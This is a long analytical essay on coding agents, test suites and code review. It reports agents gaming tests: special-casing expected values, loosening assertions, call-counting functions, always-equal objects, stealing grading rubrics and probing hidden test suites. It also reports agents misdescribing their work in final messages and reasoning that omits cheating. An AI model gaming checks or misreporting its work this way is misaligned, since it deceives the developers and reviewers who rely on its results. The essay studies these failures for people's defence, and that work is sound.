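This is a clear example of the optimisation argument. The search discarded a better program because of the tests. A developer who told the agent to continue until nearly everything passed would have got the same result. Still, anyone who opened the file would probably have noticed that most of the compiler was missing.

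The database is a more typical failure. SQL is a language for asking questions of a database, and one query can combine several operations. To list the departments with more than ten employees, for example, a query joins the table of employees to the table of departments, groups the result by department name and keeps only the groups that are large enough. In SpecBench, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each operation. Each piece worked by itself and passed its visible tests. But the grouping code couldn't use columns that came from the join, so a query that needed both failed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

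That code contains real attempts at every feature in the specification, so nobody would call it fraudulent. A reviewer reading the diff would see sensible functions with passing tests beside them. But the parts have no shared way to keep track of columns, and no visible test required one.

### Adding harder tests to the visible suite

The obvious response to the database case is to add tests that combine operations and let the agent see them. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages, first adding some tests of combined features and then tests roughly as difficult as the held-out ones. They did not change the held-out set.

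For the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 once the agent could see tests of combined features. (The 35 points is the gap for the task under the original visible tests. The program in the table above is a single bad case.) The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers think richer tests help when an agent could have handled the combinations but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

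These results don't settle much. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about 9 points in a single run. The gap is a difference between two scores, so it could shrink because an agent failed more of the new visible tests, even if its program got no better. But the experiment is evidence against the simplest form of the argument that a gamed suite just needs more tests. Adding tests sometimes worked very well, but nobody could have known in advance that it would work for the database and not for the compiler.

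Another appendix to *SpecBench* examines Claude's C Compiler, which was developed with a far better test suite. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision. In its developers' tests, the compiler passed all of the more than 900 C programs in the GCC torture suite, which compiler writers have long used. On SpecBench's C compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone under AIDE was 55 points.

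Nearly all of the failures of Claude's C Compiler came from accepting invalid programs. A C compiler should reject a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, for example, but this one accepted many such errors. The torture suite checks only that valid programs give the right output, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The compiler passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs.

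The true gap is probably larger than 14.5 points, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, which the compiler's developers had already used. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about two-thirds of the other 149.

Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking under careful human guidance. That stretches the term, since the compiler works and nobody took a shortcut. The example better supports the more modest claim that an agent working towards a test suite tends to build what the suite covers. A human team with the same suite might have left the same gap, although someone who had used a C compiler would know that it should report errors.

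### A library that nothing uses

The compilers and the database don't show what the agents would have written without tests to aim at. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared agents' work with and without such tests, on a single task at Microsoft. They asked agents to rebuild a Microsoft data table, moving it from React to Angular, which are both toolkits for web interfaces. The written task explicitly required a library, meaning a package of reusable parts that other developers can put into their own applications, and ruled out a "monolithic" demo.

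A set of 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Browser tests need a page to click on, so they ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed, but they couldn't read the test code.

The researchers tested GitHub's Copilot command-line agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it had access, and its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had access with looser instructions, which told it to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. The researchers ran each condition three times with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for a total of 18 runs.

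They also audited where the working code was for the four parts of the table that needed to keep track of something: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For each part, they checked whether the demo used the library's code or had its own copy. If it had its own copy, the library's version was either absent or dead, meaning the demo never called it.

| | No access to tests | Access, cautious instructions | Access, looser instructions |
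|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed, of 222 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Runs with a dead or absent part | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed, of 222 | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
| Runs with a dead or absent part | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests when the researchers ran them afterwards. With access, nearly every run scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of the 12 runs at least one part worked only because the agent had put the code in the demo. One run with access scored 161. The agent in that run never ran the tests, and it too produced a real library.

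The researchers confirmed the audit with an experiment called a no-op ablation. They replaced a piece of the library's code with code that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. If the demo depends on the library, some tests should fail. In one of Claude's runs, disabling the library's code for resizing columns cut the number of passing tests from 29 to 17. In one of GPT-5.5's runs, the same change left all 29 passing. Disabling each of the 12 parts that the audit had classed as dead left the number of passing tests unchanged, while disabling each of the three live parts used for comparison reduced it.

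The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose it asks for a shipping function that its website, phone app and warehouse can all use. The agent puts the correct formula in a sample web page, and the tests check the prices on that page. Every price is right, but the phone app and the warehouse have no function to call. Testing other weights on that page wouldn't reveal the problem, because the formula is correct.

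A developer would have had trouble learning any of this from the agents' final messages. GPT-5.5 ended one run by reporting that it had implemented standalone table parts with sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In another run, it said it had added services for selection, sorting and sizing. Those files existed, but the demo didn't use any of them. Both messages misdescribed what the agent had built, although their claims that the tests had passed were true or very nearly true.

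Some of the agents' notes suggest that the tests changed how they understood the job. In one run with access, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the tool that runs the tests). In a run without access, it wrote about making reusable pieces rather than a demo. Claude did better, and kept its library in use in four of its six runs with access. But it wrote no tests of its own in any of those six runs, although it wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access.

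Hiding the tests also had a drawback. Without them, the agents got between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours wrong, and a developer would have had to find and fix those. Claude's three runs under the cautious instructions came close to combining the advantages of both approaches, with a perfect score and a library that the demo used. The same instructions failed in both of the GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that, with one task, two models and three runs per condition, the study can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how common it is.

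### Incomplete work and cheating

One could fairly object that most of this isn't cheating. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs they examined into genuine solutions, programs whose features didn't work together, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare. Ma and colleagues state that their agents did not cheat, since the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. On this view, the agents finished the parts that someone was going to check and left the rest, perhaps without noticing, as junior programmers also do.

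The objection is right about the term "reward hacking". SpecBench applies it to any positive gap, even when the gap comes from a supervised and otherwise good compiler failing to reject invalid programs. A reader who takes the average gap of 45 points to mean that agents forged results will be wrong. Whether an agent cheated or misunderstood the task also affects what a team should do. Stricter rules about editing tests might stop an agent that is cheating, but they won't help one that hasn't understood how the parts of a database should fit together, whereas using a better model might.

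It is often hard to tell the two apart. Ma and colleagues find some evidence that their agents lacked integrity and some that they lacked competence. The notes about building only what the tests could observe suggest that an agent knew it was working to a proxy, but the confident final messages suggest it didn't know anything was missing. Neither their study nor SpecBench includes human programmers, so neither can show that agents leave more undone than people would under the same conditions.

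For someone deciding whether to merge, though, the motive makes little difference. The green check depends on an exit code, which depends on the tested cases, but the developer wants to know how likely the rest of the program is to work. That depends on how many wrong programs would have passed the tests and how readily the agent would settle for one. Even an agent that shows no sign of dishonesty can easily settle for one, because test results direct its effort to the failing tests and it gets no signal to continue once they pass.

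Honest but incomplete work may also cause more trouble than gamed work once it is merged. The false compiler would break on the first new program anyone gave it, but the database would answer simple queries correctly, perhaps for weeks, before someone combined two operations and got an error.

The agent's motive also matters little for the shipping function that charges $17.00 for everything above 3 kg. A customer with a 5 kg parcel pays $17.00 instead of $9.50 whether the agent misread the rule or fitted the code to the tests.

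## The case that reviewers defer to a passing check

A reviewer could catch the $17.00 price for a 5 kg parcel, because the number is in the diff and the correct price takes only a few seconds to work out. Engineers who see human review as the weak point doubt that many people do the calculation after seeing a green check. They blame automation bias, which psychologists studied in aviation long before coding agents existed. If they are right, better tests solve only part of the problem, because a suite that is usually right gives reviewers a good reason to stop checking.

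### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. An error of commission is following the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target and pressing a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always right,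 and that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
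| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student followed none of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter followed all of them. In Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka explains that people like to take shortcuts and see little reason to monitor the gauges if the computer will get it right anyway. According to the article, people also make less effort and feel less responsible for the result when they share a task, and the same seems to happen when they share it with a computer.

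The students relied on the aid even though they didn't think very highly of it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong recommendations made fewer errors, and those who felt it took some of the responsibility off them made more. (These are correlations among 39 students, so they don't show what caused what.)

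Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. Researchers reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, then made a false engine-fire message appear during a simulated flight. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how carefully they check.

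Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second person made no difference to either kind of error, although both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation didn't help, and neither did telling students they must check each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This is discouraging for a team that hopes to solve the problem with a second approval or a reminder on the pull request form.

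Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their limited attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. On this account, a person may defer to a machine without having decided to trust it, simply because they were attending to something else.

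### From gauges to diffs

Code reviewers should be less likely to defer than students in a flight simulator. A student had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone while also working a joystick. A reviewer can take all afternoon, and their only task is to look for problems. A green check also shows only that some commands ended without error, and isn't a recommendation.

It isn't clear how much these differences matter. Radiologists reading mammograms are also doing one task, and wrong suggestions from a computer make them less accurate, whatever their experience. Reviewers usually have their own work waiting too. More importantly, reviewers have no equivalent of the gauge the students could look at, which was always right. To check a price, they have to find the pricing rule and work out the answer, and few changes are as simple as a shipping charge. Checking takes a reviewer much more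 effort than it took the students, so reviewers are presumably more tempted to skip it.

Distrust of AI-written code may not be much protection. Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature* cites a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-quality tools. In that survey, 96% did not fully trust generated code to work correctly. The students in the simulator also doubted their aid but still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

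The students with the aid did better overall, which someone could cite in defense of trusting good test suites. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the events it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on the twelve it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would help overall until it was wrong on about one event in five. By that standard, relying on a test suite that rarely passes wrong code seems sensible.

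But this defence is weaker for CI. The aid helped only if a student acted on its announcements, whereas a required CI check blocks failing code by itself, however carelessly reviewers read. Human review can therefore add protection against wrong behaviour only when the code is wrong but passes the tests. Those cases correspond to the six events that the aid failed to announce, of which its users missed 41% and people without it missed 3%.

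The nearest experiment with real reviewers is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), which gave some reviewers an automated review by ChatGPT Plus as a starting point. On average, these reviewers kept 89% of the issues it listed. They also commented mostly on the places it pointed to, while reviewers who started without one varied a lot in where they commented. Keeping those issues wasn't a mistake if they were real, but the narrower focus suggests that an automated report draws reviewers' attention to what it mentions and away from the rest of the code.

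Unlike a list of issues, a green check doesn't show the reviewer where to look. It might not change how people read the code, or it might lead them to skip reading it. Psychology research doesn't yet help much with this question. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes the research on automation bias in modern, AI-using workplaces as limited.

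### Review and CI before coding agents

Reviewers took CI results into account long before AI agents opened pull requests. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Zampetti and others, who found that pull requests with successful builds (CI runs) were about 1.5 times more likely to be merged. It also cites Yu and others, who found that breaking the build raised the likelihood of rejection by 89.6%. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (Khatami and Zaidman, 2023) reports that Zampetti's team studied 69 projects and that developers sometimes merged a change despite a failed build, for instance when minor warnings caused the failure.

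None of this is necessarily deference. Code that passes its tests is better on average than code that fails them, so careful reviewers would also merge more of it. A factor of 1.5 is fairly modest, which suggests that people were also considering other things.

In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) report that passed builds encourage more review than failed ones, based on about 578,000 builds of pull requests in open-source projects. They suggest that reviewers feel more comfortable putting effort into code that has already met some standard. This is evidence against the claim that a green check makes reviewers stop looking, since one would then expect fewer comments after a successful build.

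However, that conclusion seems to come largely from the number of passed builds, which made up 69% of the total. The paper's own counts point to a different conclusion when one compares the share of builds that had review comments for each build result.

| Build result | Builds | Builds with review comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
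| Stopped by an error | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |
| Cancelled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34.3% |

Reviewers commented about equally often whether the tests passed or failed. That still counts somewhat against the simplest version of the argument, that people see a green check and approve without commenting. But a comment can be anything from a careful objection to "thanks". Reviewers may also ignore a failed build until the author has fixed it, which would lower the comment rate for failed builds and could hide a similar drop in attention to passed ones.

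Rahman and Roy also compared projects by how often they ran builds. The quarter of projects that built most often averaged 1.50 review comments per build, against 0.84 for the quarter that built least often. So frequent CI use can coincide with active review, although busy projects probably also have more reviewers.

Comparing projects before and after they adopted CI is more informative, and it shows some sign of less discussion. Khatami and Zaidman report that Cassee and others, who studied 685 projects in 2020, found about one fewer review comment per pull request after adoption. But Bernardo and colleagues note that developers made roughly as many changes to their code during review as before.

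The innocent explanation is that CI took over some of the reviewers' work. A reviewer who once wrote "this doesn't build on Windows" can now leave that to a machine. The author still fixes the problem, so there is one fewer comment but the same number of changes. Bernardo and colleagues cite a later study by Zhang and others that describes CI as replacing part of code inspection. In their own survey, 450 people from open-source projects most often mentioned automation and confidence when they explained how CI affects review.

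CI doesn't seem to have led to hasty merging either. Bernardo and colleagues found that 73% of the projects they compared had merged pull requests faster before adopting CI. More people were submitting changes after adoption, so reviewers may have been slower because they had more to do.

A sensible division of labour between tests and reviewers probably explains many of the missing comments. But that explanation is incomplete if tests and reviewers find different faults, as evidence cited by Khatami and Zaidman suggests. The steady number of changes doesn't settle the matter either, because it may include edits that authors made to get a failing build to pass, and those could have replaced changes that a reviewer would once have asked for. To distinguish deference from a division of labour, a study would have to show reviewers the same faulty code with and without a green check and compare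 how many found the fault, and none of these CI studies did that.

### What reviewers skip

Many approvals involved little visible scrutiny even when people wrote the code. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. An LGTM ("looks good to me") smell is a superficial review. When the researchers read a selection of reviews, they found the smell 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in those with them.

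The 64.7% can include changes that a reviewer read closely and had nothing to say about. The researchers found no significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the related issues after a review without comments. They did find more late commits, which are edits made after the reviewer's approval, so in those cases the project received slightly different code from what the reviewer had approved.

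The study doesn't connect silent approvals with CI, and reviewers have other reasons to approve changes without close review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers in industry who accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". They were deferring to a colleague or trying to meet a deadline. Voss defends some of this, because a team that suspected every line would ship very little, and a reviewer who doesn't scrutinize a trusted colleague's small cleanup has more attention for riskier changes. This habit makes less sense when the change is large and an agent wrote it.

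*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which about 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as readability, naming and structure, rather than whether the code gave the right answer. If reviewers judge code partly by how tidy it is, an agent that writes tidy code will give them less to object to, whether or not the code gives the right answer.

Reviewers give test files less attention than the code they test. Spadini and others found in 2018 that reviewers were less likely to discuss them. This is reasonable when a change only adds tests, because a poor new test does no immediate harm. But when a change loosens an existing test, the test file may contain the only clear evidence that something is wrong, so overlooking it is a serious problem.

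The size of a change also matters. In *What makes a code review useful?*, a newsletter on software research, Lizz reports that a smaller share of the comments on large pull requests are useful and advises teams to submit small, focused changes. Reviewers may tire, or they may be unable to keep a thousand lines in mind at once. Either way, a reviewer looking at a long diff has more reason to want a short summary of whether the code works, and the green check provides one.

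### How a large agent-written change gets approved

Suppose the shop's agent opens a pull request that adds a checkout page, with the shipping function somewhere among 1,500 new lines. The reviewer has two other pull requests waiting. The argument that reviewers defer to a passing check depends on a series of steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the green check before reading the code | Inferred from how pull requests work |
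| The green check makes approval likelier | Measured as a correlation, which better code could also explain |
| The reviewer looks less hard for faults that the check didn't report | Measured in flight simulators, inferred for CI |
| The length of the diff makes the comments less useful | Measured for large pull requests in general |
| The reviewer pays less attention to the test files | Measured before coding agents were common |
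| Tidy code and a confident summary make the reviewer less suspicious | Inferred |
| The reviewer can't ask the author why the code is as it is | True of the agent's work in part; its effect on review is inferred |

The last two steps are specific to agents. Voss describes reviewing a colleague's code as reconstructing a train of thought. A vague variable name suggests that the author wasn't sure what it held, and code that handles an empty list but not a missing one shows what the author considered and what they forgot. Mistakes tend to occur where the author stopped paying attention, so reviewers can use signs of haste to find them. In generated code, the naming and style are equally polished throughout, and an agent can call a function that doesn't exist as fluently as one that does. If Voss is right, experienced reviewers lose one of their best methods just when they have more code to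 read. Voss is arguing as a practitioner, though, and offers no measurements of this effect.

The agent's summary could make reviewers defer even more. It probably says that all the tests pass, which the green check confirms. The reviewer may count the summary and the check as two pieces of evidence, although both depend on the same tests. A true statement about the tests may also make the rest of the summary more believable. In Microsoft's data-table experiment, GPT-5.5 accurately reported that 222 tests had passed, but in the same message it described reusable parts it hadn't delivered.

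Reviewers do have someone to ask about AI-written code. The developer who gave the agent the task can explain what they wanted, and anyone with access to the session can ask the agent about its code. But the developer may never have read the function, and an agent's explanation of how it arrived at the code isn't always reliable. When small models learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, their reasoning often contained no mention of it.

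Everyone involved can also easily assume that somebody else has checked. The developer knows that a reviewer will read the change, the reviewer assumes that the developer tried it, and both can see that CI passed. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors. Voss recommends that teams state in advance that whoever approves a change will be named if it fails, regardless of what wrote it. That might work, although the same experiments found that telling people they must verify each recommendation did not.

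### Versions A and B under review

This process would play out differently for the two faulty shipping functions. Version A, the table of stored prices, doesn't change the tests, which might reassure a reviewer who had learned to look for edited ones. Anyone who compared the table with the pricing rule would notice that the rate per kilogram was missing. But the rule is in the developer's request, which the reviewer may not have open, and a table of prices doesn't look out of place in a shop's code. CI reported no problem with a 5 kg parcel because no test covered one. A reviewer who doesn't try one either makes an error of omission.

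Version B has a wrong rate and two loosened assertions. A reviewer who doesn't remember the correct rate has no reason to stop at the function. The removed lines in the test file still show the correct prices, but a tired reviewer may reach them last because an alphabetical file list puts the "tests" folder after "src".

Anthropic's advice to concentrate on intent and risk would not protect the reviewer in this case, because it works only if the tests still require what they did before the change. A reviewer who sees the loosened assertions but approves the change because the check is green makes something close to an error of commission, since the evidence against the check was on the screen.

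Warning the students about both kinds of error helped them resist wrong recommendations but didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed. If reviewers are similar, teaching them about loosened assertions might stop some changes like Version B. It would probably help less with changes like Version A, where the reviewer has to think of a 5 kg parcel unprompted.

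## How often coding agents game tests in ordinary work

Trusting the green check does little harm if agents hardly ever produce changes like Versions A and B. Researchers have measured how often agents game tests in experiments designed to tempt them, but they know much less about how often it happens in everyday pull requests.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In early 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. According to the section "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", the model occasionally special-cased the tests when it worked as a coding agent, usually by returning the expected values directly, as Version A of the shipping function does. It also sometimes edited the tests to match its code's output.

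The model usually wrote special cases for the tests only after it had tried several general solutions and debugged them repeatedly without success. Anthropic saw this mainly when the model couldn't devise a complete solution, when the tests had conflicting requirements, or when edge cases were hard to fit into general code. The model often labelled the special case in a comment, which a reviewer could notice.

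Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic made it less common before launch but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic said user testing had missed the behaviour because it "occurs infrequently in normal usage" and mostly follows several failed attempts at a coding task, but didn't say how often it occurs.

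Anthropic also searched the model's reasoning for several kinds of bad behaviour in 9,833 conversations from a general mix of prompts, and found no reward hacking. A model can therefore show no reward hacking in a large sample of its use and still game tests when it gets stuck on a program.

Later models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the pattern is still useful for estimating how often agents game tests in ordinary work. If they do it mainly when honest attempts keep failing, the rate depends on how often agents reach that point and what they do next.

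### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies what coding agents do when honest attempts fail. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests to contradict the written request, so that an honest solution can't pass. LiveCodeBench consists of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench of real issues in open-source projects, where the code is spread over many files.

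They changed the tests in two ways. For the "one-off" tasks, they altered a single expected value. In the shop's suite, the expected price for a 3 kg parcel would become $7.50, while the pricing rule in the request would still give $6.50. For the "conflicting" tasks, they kept the correct assertion and added a contradictory one, so the function would have to return both $6.50 and $7.50 for the same parcel.

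The researchers told agents to prioritize the written request and not to edit the tests. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so the researchers could treat the pass rate as the cheating rate without reading the code and guessing its purpose.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept an altered test only if both the project's real fix and the unfixed code failed it. The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

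GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The rates for o3 and three Claude models were between 39% and 70%. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. But on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was only 2.9%. Program size may not be the only reason for the difference, since the agents had a full set of tools for SWE-bench and none for LiveCodeBench.

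The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call, and others returned an object that compared as equal to anything. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests. So with the models of 2025, a reviewer might have expected edits like Version B from Claude and code like Version A from GPT-5.

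### Prompts and access to the tests

The researchers tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade editing the tests, in capital letters. The two loosest asked for a function that followed the specification, and one of them added that it should pass all the tests. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt instructed the agent to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, and not to adapt the code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks.

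On SWE-bench, adding a paragraph of strict instructions to the prompt reduced test gaming but didn't stop it. The rate fell only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Other researchers have found prompts even less effective at preventing reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports a 2025 result from METR, which evaluates AI models. With METR's original prompt, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced it to 70%. When METR asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

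Restricting access to the tests was more reliable. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, the same drawback as in Microsoft's data-table experiment. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the original tasks and prevented edits like Version B, but it didn't prevent special-casing. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.

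### From a cheating rate to a frequency

A rate of 76% doesn't mean that GPT-5 gamed three-quarters of the changes it wrote for its users. Every task in the experiment was impossible, whereas in an ordinary project the tests mostly agree with the request and an agent that can do the work has no need to cheat. If agents game tests only when they are stuck, then

share of changes gamed = share on which the agent gets stuck × share of those on which it games the tests

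If an agent got stuck on one change in fifty and gamed the tests 54% of the time when stuck, it would game about 1% of its changes. If its users gave it harder work and it got stuck on one change in five, it would game about 11%. *ImpossibleBench* estimates only how often a stuck agent games the tests, which is roughly its willingness to cheat under pressure.

Even that factor could be quite different in ordinary work. Few developers write prompts as strict as the strictest one in the experiment, and many ask the agent to continue until the tests pass, which would tend to raise the rate of gaming. However, an agent that stops and reports a contradictory test scores zero in the experiment, the same score as broken code, whereas a developer would find the report useful and could answer it.

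Cheating is also less clearly defined outside the experiment. If a test contradicts a sentence in a real request, the test may be right and the sentence carelessly written, in which case an agent that followed the test would be doing its job. The researchers removed this doubt by telling agents that the specification took priority, but developers seldom say so.

The formula also leaves out incomplete work that agents deliver when they aren't stuck, such as the libraries with missing parts in the data-table experiment.

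### Rates from 2026

By 2026, researchers were reporting high rates of test gaming in newer models too. Rogero reviews many of these results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. His review collects notable findings, so it can't show what is typical.

METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run in the same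 set-up.

These figures don't measure how often agents game tests in pull requests. Most of the behaviour is finding answers that somebody has published or hidden, and the shop's pricing function has no published answer to find. If another project had already fixed the same bug, the shop's developers would probably be glad if the agent copied the fix. Cursor's result is a serious problem for anyone who uses benchmark scores to compare models, but it is weak evidence about whether agents loosen assertions.

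METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite. This matters to teams that copy StrongDM's method, which depends on agents not being able to see the scenarios used to test them. Those teams would need to protect the scenarios from an agent that tries to find them.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, supports the idea that agents game tests when they are stuck. According to Rogero, a key finding was that models that don't reward hack on the standard tasks may do so on harder versions. A low rate of reward hacking on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on hard ones.

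Thaman also found that in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning. A person or program looking only for an admission would miss the other 28%. Anthropic had found a more extreme version in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained grading code that gave away an answer. When the model switched to that answer, its reasoning never acknowledged the code as the cause. Any count that depends on what models write about their own cheating is therefore likely to be too low.

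Developers' own figures can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally contained incorrect results for an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic first published the correct results with a later model. It corrected the original card a few weeks later, more than three months after the card's release.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

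SpecBench found smaller gaps between visible and held-out test scores in stronger models, but Rogero argues that stronger models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. He calls the results mixed on whether they do so more often. Cursor found that stronger models generally reward hacked more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

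These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Most of the gap in SpecBench comes from honest but incomplete work, such as a database whose operations don't work together. A stronger model leaves less unfinished, so its gap can shrink even if it games tests as often as a weaker one.

On an impossible task, greater skill can make an agent look less honest, because it passes only if its cheat works. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks as honest as one that never tried. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-4.1 cheated successfully so rarely that there were only 13 of its transcripts to classify. It may have tried to cheat less often than GPT-5, or its attempts may have failed more often.

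Suppose a weak agent gets stuck on 20% of a team's tasks and games the tests in 10% of those cases, while a strong agent gets stuck on 4% and games the tests in half of them. Both agents game the tests on 2% of their tasks overall, even though the strong one would do so five times as often on impossible tasks. If the team then gave the strong agent harder work, so that it also got stuck on 20% of its tasks, it would game the tests on 10% of them overall.

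So SpecBench's result and the findings that stronger models cheat more could both be right. How often agents game tests in ordinary work depends heavily on whether teams use a better model for the same tasks or for harder ones. Training matters too, as the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successors suggests.

The growing sophistication of these cheats could cause trouble even if their rate stayed the same. A function that counts its own calls is much harder to recognise as a cheat than a special case labelled with a comment, especially if the reviewer has already seen that the tests passed.

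### Merged changes in Java projects

If agents often loosened or deleted tests to get a green check, their pull requests should change existing tests more often than people's do. The best evidence on this comes from Milanese and colleagues, who found traces of a coding agent in 18,375 of the 114,134 merged pull requests in their 391 Java projects. They call these agent-supported, since a developer may have done some of the work, and the rest human-authored.

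When the researchers compared pull requests within each project and allowed for the size of the change, they found that in a typical project 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones. The rates were nearly equal across all the projects combined because agent-supported pull requests were concentrated in projects where people change tests less.

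They report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 here means the event was less common in agent-supported pull requests. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of tests: those linked to the code the pull request changed, those that accompanied unrelated code changes, and those in pull requests that changed only tests. The percentages are the model's estimates for the first kind in a typical project, among pull requests that changed both code and tests.

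| What the pull request did to tests | Human-authored | Agent-supported | Odds ratio, all three kinds |
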